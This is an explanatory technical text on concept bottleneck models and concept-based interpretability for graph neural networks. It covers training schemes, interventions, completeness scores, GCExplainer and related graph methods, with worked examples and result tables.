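# Concept-based interpretability for graphs, tabular data and reinforcement learning

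## What a concept bottleneck is and what image data made easy

Concept-based interpretability explains a neural network's output through properties people can name, such as "bone spur" or "red wing". Its best-known design, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts a list of concepts from the input and then computes its output from that list alone. A person can read the list, change an entry they disagree with and see what the output becomes.

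Most experience with concept bottlenecks comes from images. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers, two of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025, and found that over 80% use only images. Of the 108 entries in its main table, 91 use only images, seven include tabular data and none takes a graph as input. The survey describes one extension to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting. These counts indicate the proportions of the field, but the table is incomplete. It omits *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024), which built a concept bottleneck for reinforcement learning.

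### Two functions in a row

The name comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who revived an older idea from face and animal recognition. Write x for the input, c for the true values of its k concepts (the concept label) and y for the target. The concept predictor g maps x to predicted concepts ĉ = g(x). The output predictor f maps those to a prediction, so that

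ŷ = f(g(x)).

The input can influence ŷ only through ĉ, hence the name "bottleneck". An ordinary network can be turned into such a model by resizing one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. Training requires triples (x, c, y), but the model needs only x at test time.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was grading knee arthritis from 36,369 x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In both, g was a large pretrained image network. The output predictor f was small, with three layers for the x-rays and a single linear layer for the birds. A linear f remains by far the most common choice in the papers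 that Knab and colleagues reviewed, because a reader can inspect its weights one by one.

### Three ways to train it

Let L_C measure the error on a concept and L_Y the error on the target. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes.

- Independent training fits g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). Here f learns from the true concepts, although at test time it receives predicted ones.
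- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y). Now f learns from the predictions it will actually receive, errors included.
- Joint training fits both parts at once. It minimises the sum, over all training examples, of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where j runs over the concepts and λ > 0 sets how much the concepts count.

Joint training turns into ordinary training without concepts as λ approaches zero, and behaves like sequential training as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gives the same values and cautions that results depend heavily on the choice of λ.

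| Training scheme | Arthritis grade, RMSE | Bird species, error | X-ray concepts, RMSE | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

RMSE is root mean square error, and the arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3. A probe is a linear model that researchers fit after the network is trained, to predict a concept from its internal activations.

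The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by more than six percentage points under independent or sequential training. Joint training closed most of this gap because it lets the task loss reshape the concepts. This also makes leakage more likely, where a concept's value carries task information that is not part of the concept's meaning.

Concepts can also save data. With about a quarter of the x-rays, the sequential model matched a standard network trained on all of them, though the birds showed no such saving. For a simple linear case Koh and colleagues derived a bound that suggests when to expect one. With many training examples, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

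((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where d is the number of input values, σ_Y² the noise in the target and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. Take ten concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1. With 1,000 input values the ratio is at most 0.10. With 20 input values, a plausible width for a table, the bound rises to about 0.55. The guarantee is strongest where the raw input is very wide and the concepts are few and clean, which describes an image well.

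### Changing a concept by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept at test time with another value, usually the true one, and f then recomputes the output. Formally, a person picks a set S of concepts to correct, and the corrected list contains the true value cᵢ for each concept in S and the prediction ĉᵢ for every other concept.

Suppose a toy model predicts severe arthritis from two concepts, "bone spur" and "normal joint space". For one x-ray, g outputs the scores (0.2, 0.9). The output predictor is linear with weights (3, −1), and it predicts "severe" when the weighted sum exceeds zero. The sum is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.3, so the prediction is "not severe". A radiologist sees a bone spur in the x-ray and sets the first score to 1. The sum becomes 3 × 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 2.1, and the prediction changes to "severe" without any retraining.

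Suppose the joint space is in fact normal and the arthritis is severe, and the radiologist corrects only the second concept, from 0.9 to 1. The sum falls from −0.3 to −0.4. The concepts are now more accurate, but the prediction is further from the truth, because the small error in the second concept was partly offsetting the large error in the first. Correcting both gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the right answer. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define the harm of correcting S as the average task loss after the correction minus the average task loss before it, so harm is positive when an accurate correction makes the model's predictions worse on average.

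Correcting concepts mostly helped in the original experiments. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always knows the true value, and correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independently trained model did best, as expected, since its f had been trained on true concepts. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other two models. These results are a reason to train the parts independently if a person will check every concept, and to avoid doing so if the model will run unattended.

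Koh and colleagues found that with λ = 0.01 on the x-rays, inserting the true concepts slightly increased the error, because the jointly trained units no longer lined up well with the concepts they were named after. They also found that replacing the three-layer f with a linear one made interventions less effective, even though accuracy beforehand was similar, and they could not explain why. Good task accuracy and good concept accuracy together do not guarantee that corrections will work, so a builder has to test the corrections directly.

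In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes each concept's raw score as input, before it is converted to a probability, and a raw score has no natural value for "true". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues therefore set its score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected attributes in groups, so that one answer about wing colour corrected every wing-colour unit. Giving f probabilities instead of raw scores made corrections simpler and more effective, but raised the joint model's species error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

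Real correctors make mistakes. On a robot-classification task, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares a perfect corrector, an expert and a language model. In one setting, a concept bottleneck model started at 84.5% accuracy. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot brought accuracy to 91.8% with the perfect corrector, 88.6% with the expert and 83.9% with the language model. When the expert corrected all uncertain concepts, accuracy fell to 86.0%.

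An intervention changes a number inside the model, and its effect on the prediction does not by itself show cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Entering the true value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

### Whether the concepts are enough

Perfectly predicted concepts are of little use if they omit what the task depends on. Completeness is the degree to which the task can be solved from the concepts alone. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a score for a trained network:

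completeness = (a_concepts − a_random) / (a_model − a_random).

Here a_model is the network's accuracy, a_random is the accuracy of random guessing, and a_concepts is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores alone. If a network is right 90% of the time on a balanced two-class task and a_concepts is 80%, completeness is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. To estimate a_concepts, Yeh and colleagues trained a small network to map the concept scores back into the layer they came from, then ran its output through the remaining, unchanged layers and measured the accuracy.

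Their example shows why counting concepts can't measure completeness. Suppose each of m concepts is independently present with probability one half, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are present. With all m concepts, the completeness score is 1. If one is removed, the rest predict the output no better than chance, so the score drops to 0, however large m is. In most tasks, removing one concept lowers the score less. When the score is low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labeling more concepts that might matter to the model and measuring again.

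A bottleneck model loses accuracy when its concepts leave out information the task needs, because f receives only the concepts. Builders often add a side channel, which passes f a few extra unlabelled numbers computed from the input. This recovers the accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may contain its own version of a concept, so f can still rely on that version after someone corrects the named one.

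Verghese and colleagues measured that drawback on the bird data. They drew 80 different sets of 50 attributes, trained models with a side channel on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without special training, even correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198. Adding a training loss that rewards good predictions after full correction fixed this, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than with no correction. Also penalizing each correction that raised the loss cut this share to 51.4%. The harm was small even at the worst point, where the loss averaged 0.0054 above the uncorrected loss without this penalty and 0.0004 with it. Corrections did more harm when the attribute sets were less complete. Verghese and colleagues think corrections probably do harm because f learns how the predicted concepts and the side channel vary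 together, and a correction changes only the concepts.

### Built in, or added afterwards

Yeh and colleagues developed a post hoc method, which describes a trained network in terms of concepts without changing how it computes its output. In a bottleneck, the concepts are part of the computation, so changing one changes the output by construction.

Post hoc analysis requires no retraining and does not reduce accuracy, and it may be the only option when someone else has trained the network. But it works only if the network has learned the concepts. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to their standard networks, the concept error on the bird data was about 9%, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe does not give its user a way to change one concept in the activations without changing others. A probe may therefore show that the network represents a narrow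 joint space without showing whether the predicted grade depends on that representation.

Koh and colleagues found that a shared network that predicts concepts and target side by side was the most accurate model on the bird data, with 16.2% error. But the network doesn't use the predicted concepts to compute the species, so editing them doesn't change the predicted species.

### A graph, a table row, a decision process

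A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of them. In a molecule the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges, and both can have features, such as the element or the type of bond. Graphs differ in size, and their nodes have no natural order. Graph neural networks deal with this through message passing, which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) describes in a general form. Each node v starts with a vector h_v of its own features. In every round it collects messages from its neighbours w and updates its vector:

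m_v = Σ_w M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), and then h_v ← U(h_v, m_v).

The vector e_vw describes the edge, and M and U are functions that the network learns. After the last round, a readout function combines all node vectors into one prediction for the graph and must give the same result regardless of the order of the nodes.

Three nodes in a chain, A–B–C, start with the values 1, 2 and 4, and in each round every node adds its neighbours' values to its own. After one round the values are 3, 7 and 6. After two, A's value is 3 + 7 = 10, which depends on C although no edge joins A and C, because B's 7 already included C's 4. In general, k rounds gather information from everything within k hops of a node, as *DGL-LifeSci* (2021) describes for molecules.

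A table row is simpler, with a fixed number of entries, one per column. Each column has a name and often a unit, such as age in years or income per month. A row can mix numbers with categories, such as type of contract. Neighbouring columns may be unrelated, whereas neighbouring pixels usually show the same object.

Reinforcement learning has no list of inputs with right answers. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which Ye and colleagues define by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards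 from state s when the agent follows π. If the next three rewards are certain to be 0, 0 and 1, with nothing afterwards, and γ = 0.9, then V(s) = 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest possible value. A concept bottleneck fits easily into the policy as π(s) = f(g(s)), where g maps the state to concepts and f maps the concepts to probabilities over actions.

### What images supplied

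So the formula also applies to graphs, tabular data and reinforcement learning, but these settings don't automatically come with some conveniences that researchers could take for granted in the image experiments.

CUB came with noisy attribute labels, which Koh and colleagues cleaned by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. All training photographs of a species therefore share one list of concept labels, and an independently trained f is trained on at most 200 different lists. The x-ray labels vary from patient to patient. For both datasets, someone had already decided which concepts matter and recorded them. When a dataset has only inputs and targets, the concepts and their labels have to come from somewhere else.

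If a photograph of a bird has no concept labels, almost anyone can still label the colour of its wing, even without knowing the species. X-rays are also images, but labelling them requires a radiologist. For a drawing of a molecule with forty atoms or a patient's row of blood values, we need to ask who can identify the concepts present and how long each answer takes.

Since about 2023, many builders of concept bottlenecks have skipped human annotation. Knab and colleagues describe a procedure in which a language model proposes concept names, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, trained to match images with text, scores how well each name fits each image. They add that this may only swap one demanding assumption, that labels are available, for another, that a pretrained model fits the domain. This leaves open the question of what could replace such a model when the input is not an image.

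A single pixel means nothing to a reader, so any layer of named concepts makes an image model easier to understand. Inputs such as an "age" column in a table or a carbon atom in a molecular graph already have names, so concepts for these data must add something beyond a readable name.

Lastly, the photographs existed before training began, and the model's outputs could not change them. The design does tolerate some change in the data. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, paired each species with one type of place during training, and shuffled the pairs for the test. The standard network then had a species error of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. But that was a single shift, which the experimenters made after training. A reinforcement learning agent reaches new states as it learns to act better, so it is unclear when in training someone should label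 the concepts, and in which states.

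## Graphs: finding concepts without labels

On a graph, a concept is usually a node's position in a motif, such as "top node of a house", where a house is a triangle on top of a square. This is because message passing makes each node's vector a summary of its neighbourhood. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) therefore represents concepts with small subgraphs.

Real graph datasets often lack labels for such concepts. Mutagenicity, a collection of 4,337 molecules, labels each molecule as mutagenic or not, but doesn't mark which atoms belong to a ring or a nitro group (NO2, one nitrogen with two oxygens). Reddit-Binary represents discussion threads as graphs, with users as nodes and their interactions as edges, and labels only the type of thread. Earlier researchers suggested looking for rings and nitro groups in the molecules and star shapes in the threads, but these suggestions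 don't provide concept labels for individual nodes.

Koh and colleagues chose their concepts first and then trained a network to predict them. Without labels, a network first learns to group similar nodes while it trains on the task, and a person tries to name the groups afterwards.

### Clustering the nodes of a trained network

GCExplainer is a post hoc method. Its user works through five steps.

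1. Train a graph neural network on the task. Magister and colleagues aimed for at least 95% accuracy when classifying nodes and 85% when classifying whole graphs.
2. Record every node's vector after the last message-passing round, without compressing it.
3. Group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Each cluster counts as one concept.
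4. For each cluster, draw the five nodes nearest the centre, together with all their neighbours up to n hops away.
5. Compare the drawings, name the concept, and adjust k or n if the five do not match.

To explain the prediction for a node, the user looks up the node's cluster. For a whole graph, the user collects the clusters of all its nodes.

Two scores help with the choice of k and n. For completeness, Magister and colleagues train a decision tree to predict the target from the cluster number and report its accuracy. Unlike the score of Yeh and colleagues, this one makes no correction for random guessing. For concept purity they use the graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of the edits that turn one graph into another:

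GED(G₁, G₂) = min Σᵢ c(eᵢ),

where the eᵢ are edits, such as adding or deleting an edge, c is the cost of each, and the minimum runs over all sequences of edits that turn G₁ into G₂. A house has five nodes and six edges. If one drawing shows a plain house and another shows a house with one extra edge, and each edit costs 1, the distance is 1. A pure concept has distance 0, so a low "purity score" is good.

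Magister and colleagues tested the method on the two real datasets and on five synthetic ones, made by attaching known motifs to a base graph. BA-Shapes starts with a random, highly connected graph of 300 nodes and adds 80 house-shaped motifs and 70 random edges. The task is to classify each node as part of the base graph or as the top, middle or bottom of a house. BA-Community joins two such graphs and doubles the number of classes to eight. BA-Grid uses three-by-three grids instead of houses. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches grids to one.

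| Dataset | Network accuracy | Completeness | Mean edit distance | Highest edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.956 | 0.964 | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| BA-Community | 0.990 | 0.678 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| BA-Grid | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.955 | 0.949 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.957 | 0.965 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.869 | 0.713 | 7.0 | 14.5 |
| Reddit-Binary | 0.899 | 0.967 | 5.4 | 14.0 |

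Completeness exceeds the network's own accuracy on four datasets because the decision tree is a new classifier that learns its own mapping from clusters to targets. So a high score, like an accurate probe, does not show that the network itself uses the concepts. The score of 0.713 on Mutagenicity is weaker than it looks, since random guessing would already reach about 0.5. If the two classes were equally common, the formula of Yeh and colleagues would give (0.713 − 0.5) / (0.869 − 0.5) = 0.58.

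The low completeness on BA-Community has a different cause, according to Magister and colleagues. Nodes from the two base graphs take up many of the clusters, which leaves too few to separate the six kinds of house node.

Magister and colleagues also varied the number of clusters k and the number of hops n on BA-Shapes. Completeness rose from 0.810 with five clusters to 0.964 with ten, and was 0.956 with fifteen. The number of hops affects only the drawings. With one hop, part of the house is missing, and with three, the drawing includes many pieces of the base graph. They settled on k = 10 and n = 2, which had a mean edit distance of 3.4, although other settings gave purer concepts. The distance was 1.0 with k = 5 and n = 2, and exactly 0 with k = 15 and n = 3. They advise users to choose n themselves, with the score as a guide.

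### Building the clusters into the network

GCExplainer clusters nodes outside the network, so changing a node's cluster number doesn't change the network's prediction. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero et al., 2022) moves the clustering inside the network, into a layer called the Concept Encoder Module. A network with this layer is called a Concept Graph Network. A later version, *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero et al., 2023), renames the layer the Concept Distillation Module. The message-passing layers and this module together form g. The computation runs as follows.

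1. Message passing gives node i a vector h_i with m entries.
2. A softmax turns the entries into positive numbers that sum to 1: q̃_iu = exp(h_iu) / Σᵥ exp(h_iv).
3. Normalisation divides these by a maximum: q_i = q̃_i / (max q̃ + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The result is the node's fuzzy code.
4. A threshold turns each entry of the fuzzy code into 1 if it is at least 0.5 and into 0 otherwise. Two nodes have the same concept exactly when their binary codes match.
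5. The output predictor f receives the fuzzy code of the node. To classify a whole graph, it receives the average of the fuzzy codes of all nodes.

With m entries there are up to 2^m binary codes, so ten entries allow 1,024 concepts. The user sets this upper limit, and training determines how many codes the nodes occupy. In GCExplainer the user must set the exact number of clusters.

Magister and colleagues illustrate the encoding with two nodes, whose vectors are [−1.2, 2.3] and [2.2, 1.8]. The fuzzy codes they print, [0.0293, 0.9707] and [0.5987, 0.4013], are the values after the softmax in step 2, before the normalisation. The result of step 3 depends on which maximum is used.

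| Calculation | First node | Second node | Binary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | [0.03, 0.97] | [0.60, 0.40] | [0, 1] and [1, 0] |
| Divide by the largest value any node has in that position | [0.05, 1.00] | [1.00, 0.41] | [0, 1] and [1, 0] |
| Divide by the node's own largest value | [0.03, 1.00] | [1.00, 0.67] | [0, 1] and [1, 1] |

The printed formula takes the maximum over i, the index of the nodes, which is the second row. Another example in the same paper, a node with the fuzzy code [0.21, 0.93], fits this reading. These entries sum to more than 1, so they cannot come from a softmax alone. Dividing the node's values by their own maximum would make one entry almost exactly 1. The group's later papers use the same "normalised softmax" and refer to the earlier work for it, so anyone who reuses the module should check which maximum the code computes.

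Some normalisation is necessary to get close to 2^m codes. Softmax entries sum to 1, so at most one can exceed one half, and a code such as [1, 1] would practically never occur. But dividing by a maximum over nodes makes each node's code depend on the other nodes processed with it. If the network processed the second node alone, each entry would be divided by itself and the code would be [1, 1] instead of [1, 0]. This is not a problem on BA-Shapes, which is a single graph. When molecules arrive in batches, however, the same atom may change concept from one batch to the next unless the builder keeps the normalisation fixed, for instance by storing the maxima from training.

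For f, Magister and colleagues use a Logic Explained Network. Its first layer learns a weight for each concept, and training favours solutions that use only a few concepts. The trained network yields a logical rule for each class. On BA-Shapes, one rule assigns a node to "middle of a house" if it has either of two concepts: a middle node on the same side as the edge to the base graph, or one on the far side. People read the binary codes, but f receives the fuzzy ones, which could leak extra information into its predictions.

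Without concept labels, the training loss has no L_C term. Training rewards codes that help with the task, whether or not they correspond to something a person would recognise.

### From nodes to whole graphs

Averaging over nodes dilutes the signal from a small group of nodes more in larger graphs, a problem that images did not have. Suppose one entry of the code is 1 for the three atoms of a nitro group and 0 for all others. The average is 0.15 in a molecule with 20 atoms and 0.075 in one with 40. Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) report in *Subgraph Concept Networks* that neither GCExplainer nor the Concept Encoder Module reveals meaningful clusters after averaging, and they attribute this to the dilution.

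Their remedy softly divides each graph into K subgraphs, processes each with its own message-passing layers, and gives each an importance score between 0 and 1. The K scores form the concept for the whole graph. This complicates the loss, which needs four terms besides the task loss. These terms favor, for example, assigning connected nodes to the same subgraph and using all K subgraphs.

The completeness score also needs to change. Magister and Liò (*Concept Graph Convolutions*, 2026) point out that one node's concept is a poor basis for predicting the label of a whole graph, so they count how often each concept occurs. A molecule with 27 atoms in one concept and three in another becomes (27, 3), and the decision tree predicts the label from these counts. The counts are needed for tasks that depend on the number of motifs, where a simpler list of which concepts are present would fail.

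Both earlier methods explain the node vectors only after message passing has finished. Magister and Liò also address this gap, using a layer that sends concept codes along the edges, mixed with ordinary vectors. A learned number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much an edge's weight depends on the concepts at its two ends versus the structure of the graph. A penalty pulls γ towards 0.8, so its final value reflects the designers' preference as well as the data.

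### How the Concept Encoder Module performed

Magister and colleagues compared Concept Graph Networks with plain networks of the same size on the seven datasets above. They trained each model from five random starting points. To explain the plain networks, they used GCExplainer with 30 clusters on BA-Community, Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, and 10 on the other four datasets. The concept codes had 10 or 20 entries.

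Accuracy was similar or better with the module. The largest gain, about 8%, was on Tree-Cycles, where results also varied less between runs. The comparison somewhat favours the new model because Magister and colleagues tuned the layer width and learning rate on the Concept Graph Network, partly by its test accuracy, and then gave the plain network the same settings. The results are good evidence that the module does not reduce accuracy much on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy.

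Completeness was up to about 12% higher than with GCExplainer, with clear gains on Tree-Grid, BA-Shapes, BA-Community and Mutagenicity. It was lower on Reddit-Binary, which Magister and colleagues attribute to a single run. The decision tree received the concept code for the new method and the cluster number for GCExplainer. A ten-entry code can distinguish far more groups than 10 or 30 clusters can, which may explain part of the gain, although increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 15 had not helped GCExplainer on BA-Shapes.

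The purity results need more caution. Edit distances were close to zero on the synthetic datasets and slightly worse than GCExplainer's on the two real ones. But Magister and colleagues report the distance for the purest concept in each model, and they compare only subgraphs of at most 10 to 13 nodes because the edit distance is slow to compute. In the original GCExplainer experiments, the purest concept had a distance of 0 on six of the seven datasets, including Mutagenicity, where the mean was 7.0. So a model can have a minimum near zero and still contain many impure concepts. The 2023 version summarises the comparison as 4.8% higher completeness and 36.5% lower purity scores on average.

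The logic rules had fewer than three terms on average and classified at least 90% of nodes correctly on every synthetic dataset. Rules for the real datasets were somewhat less accurate.

Interventions work differently when the concepts have no labels, because there are no true values to copy. In the example, the node with the fuzzy code [0.21, 0.93] has the binary code [0, 1], which a person has named "grid node" because most nodes with this code belong to grids. The node is misclassified, and an expert who looks at its neighbourhood sees a circle. Most circle nodes have the code [1, 1], so the expert enters that code instead, and f recomputes the class.

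Such corrections raised accuracy to 100% on BA-Grid and BA-Shapes, but accuracy rose more slowly on BA-Community. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, fewer than ten interventions raised accuracy by up to about 10%. Correcting ten single molecules would barely change accuracy in a dataset of thousands, so each intervention presumably affected a whole group of graphs. The expert in the example starts from a node known to be misclassified. In practice, nobody would know which predictions are wrong, so the gain could be smaller.

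### Formulas and neurons from a finished network

Someone who cannot retrain the network has options besides GCExplainer's drawings. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues, 2023) combined GCExplainer with Logic Explained Networks to explain a network that predicts cancer from slides of breast tissue.

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces GLGExplainer, which starts from explanations of single predictions. An existing tool, PGExplainer, scores every edge by its importance for one prediction. GLGExplainer keeps the edges that score above a threshold, which leaves one or more disconnected pieces. A second graph network turns each piece into a vector, and training pulls the vectors towards a small number of learned prototypes, which serve as the concepts.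 A Logic Explained Network then learns to reproduce the original network's predictions from the prototypes found in each graph, and yields a formula for each class.

Azzolin and colleagues built a dataset, BAMultiShapes, to test whether the method finds combinations. Its 1,000 graphs can contain houses, grids and wheels. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of these three motifs, and to class 0 if it has none, one or all three. The extracted formulas classified 98% of test graphs correctly. However, the formula for class 0 lists only single prototypes, so it omits the graphs with all three motifs. A reader can see this omission and investigate whether it comes from the network or the explainer. Azzolin and colleagues see finding wrong rules in trained networks as a main use of the method.

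On Mutagenicity, two prototypes were enough for formulas with 83% accuracy, and on a network of contacts between hospital staff and patients the formulas reached 84%. Accuracy here means agreement with the true labels. Azzolin and colleagues separately measure agreement with the original network, which they call fidelity. Fidelity matters more for judging an explanation, since a formula can classify molecules correctly without reflecting what the network does. Their "concept purity" measures how well each cluster groups pieces with the same motif, so high values are good and the scores cannot be compared with an edit distance.

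The method also cannot correct errors made in its first step. If PGExplainer misses half a ring, no prototype can restore it. The threshold for keeping edges is partly guesswork. On two of the three datasets, Azzolin and colleagues sort the edges by importance and cut at the first weight that differs from the previous one by at least 40%.

In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) study single neurons, meaning single entries of the node vectors. They write down simple properties, such as "is an oxygen atom" or "is next to a carbon atom", and search for the description that best matches where a neuron is active. The search combines properties with "and", "or" and "not", keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. A candidate's score is the number of nodes that both activate the neuron and fit the description,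 divided by the number that do either, multiplied by the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on nodes that fit the description.

Suppose five nodes have activations 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.3, a node counts as active above 0.5, and a description fits the first three nodes. Two nodes are both active and described, and three are active, described or both, so the first fraction is 2/3. The described nodes account for 1.7 of the total activation of 2.0, so the second fraction is 0.85. The score is 2/3 × 0.85 ≈ 0.57, and a perfect match would score 1.

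In a network trained on MUTAG, another collection of molecules, the search found one neuron that responds to carbon rings and at least three that respond to nitro groups. In a network that sorts film collaborations by genre, one neuron responded to people with at most seven connections and favoured "action", while another responded to people with at most five and favoured "romance". The descriptions are precise, but few people would associate "at most five connections" with romance.

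Each concept comes with a description, so users don't have to name the concepts themselves, as they do with GCExplainer. But the search can find only concepts that can be expressed using its list of simple properties. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, the neurons that mattered most for predictions typically scored around 0.5, so the descriptions captured them only partly. Several neurons often serve nearly the same function, so switching one off is a poor test of whether its concept matters.

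Xuanyuan and colleagues also trained networks for 1 to 400 passes through the data. Scores generally fell with longer training. In a ten-layer network, they also fell in deeper layers. On MUTAG, two networks trained for 100 and 400 passes had the same test accuracy but clearly different scores. This suggests recording the scores during training and stopping once accuracy no longer improves.

### Recognising a failure

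An impure cluster is the easiest failure to see, because the five drawings look different. If they show different motifs, k is probably too small, and if they share a motif with varying attachments, n is probably too large. Sometimes changing k or n doesn't help. One BA-Community concept had an edit distance of 11 because it collected nodes of the base graph, which has no repeating shape. Such a cluster can still be useful for the task, because the network has to recognise the base graph too. Drawing only the largest subgraph that all examples share would remove the clutter, but Magister and colleagues say this takes too much computation even for small graphs. Edit distance also becomes infeasible to compute for larger subgraphs, so their 2026 evaluation leaves out purity.

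The Concept Encoder Module is more likely to produce too many concepts. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary it created many very small clusters, so Magister and colleagues reduced the code to ten entries while keeping 40 units in the other layers. Some of the remaining clusters contained a single node. For these, four of the five drawings show nodes from other concepts, and a user who does not check the cluster size will compare unrelated examples. A tiny cluster may also be a real but rare motif. On BA-Shapes, one was a house that a random edge had joined to the base graph by its top node. The team could confirm this because they knew how the dataset was made.

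On Mutagenicity, the researchers found another single-member cluster and, as computer scientists, could not tell what it meant. A chemist might recognise the structure or might also find no meaning in it. Even a concept with an obvious name can mislead. One cluster clearly showed ring structures, but only some of its molecules were mutagenic, so "ring" alone does not explain a prediction. A builder should therefore check the class labels within each cluster before naming it, and ask a domain expert about the clusters that the rules use most. If the expert can list the relevant motifs beforehand, predefining the concepts avoids the naming problem.

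## Graphs: computing or predefining the concepts

Predefined concepts need labels, and for graphs a program can often supply them. A computer stores a graph as exact lists of nodes and edges, so a few lines of code can look for a ring or check the colours of a node's neighbours. Labelling any concept with an exact definition takes only computing time.

### Labels from the steps of an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning*, Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) took their concept labels from classical graph algorithms. They trained graph networks to imitate an algorithm one step at a time. Running the algorithm itself gives the correct state of every node after each step, and the labels follow from these states.

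The simplest case is breadth-first search, which visits the nodes of a graph outwards from a starting node. It needs two concepts, "visited" and "has a visited neighbour". In the experiments, each node counts as its own neighbour. For the chain A–B–C with A as the start, the concept labels before the first step are then (1, 1) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. After the step, A and B should be visited and C should not, so the second concept alone gives the right output.

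Earlier networks of this kind encode each node's state as a vector, update it by message passing and decode the output directly from the result. To add the bottleneck, Georgiev and colleagues split the decoder in two. The first part, which completes g, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept. The second part, f, computes the node's output from those numbers alone. They trained the whole network jointly on the sum of the losses for concepts, outputs and stopping.

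The decision to stop depends on the whole graph, and a single unvisited node can be the only reason to continue. Averaging over nodes would dilute that node's signal, as happens in the Concept Encoder Module on large graphs. Georgiev and colleagues therefore used a layer designed to represent logical combinations of simple statements. This layer takes the node vectors as input rather than the concepts, so the stopping decision bypasses the bottleneck. The researchers found a rule for it separately, by trying combinations of concept values until they found one where, at every training step, the algorithm continued exactly when some node had that combination. For breadth-first search, the combination is "not visited, but has a visited neighbour". Trying combinations takes exponentially longer as the number of concepts grows, so this method works only for short lists of concepts.

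The second algorithm colours a graph so that neighbours have different colours. Each node has a random priority. When an uncoloured node has the highest priority among its uncoloured neighbours, it takes the first colour that none of its neighbours has. The algorithm has seven concepts: whether the node has a colour, whether it has priority, and whether each of five colours occurs next to it. The third, Kruskal's algorithm, finds the lowest-weight set of edges that connects all nodes. It goes through the edges from lightest to heaviest and keeps each one that joins two parts not yet connected. Its three concepts describe edges instead of nodes.

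The training graphs had 20 nodes, or eight for Kruskal's algorithm, and the test graphs had up to 100. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Task | Standard, 20 nodes | Bottleneck, 20 nodes | Standard, 100 nodes | Bottleneck, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, final output | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring, final output | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Colouring, when to stop | 98.8% | 99.6% | 95.1% | 98.6% |
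| Kruskal's algorithm, final output | 93.7% | 94.0% | 86.7% | 91.3% |

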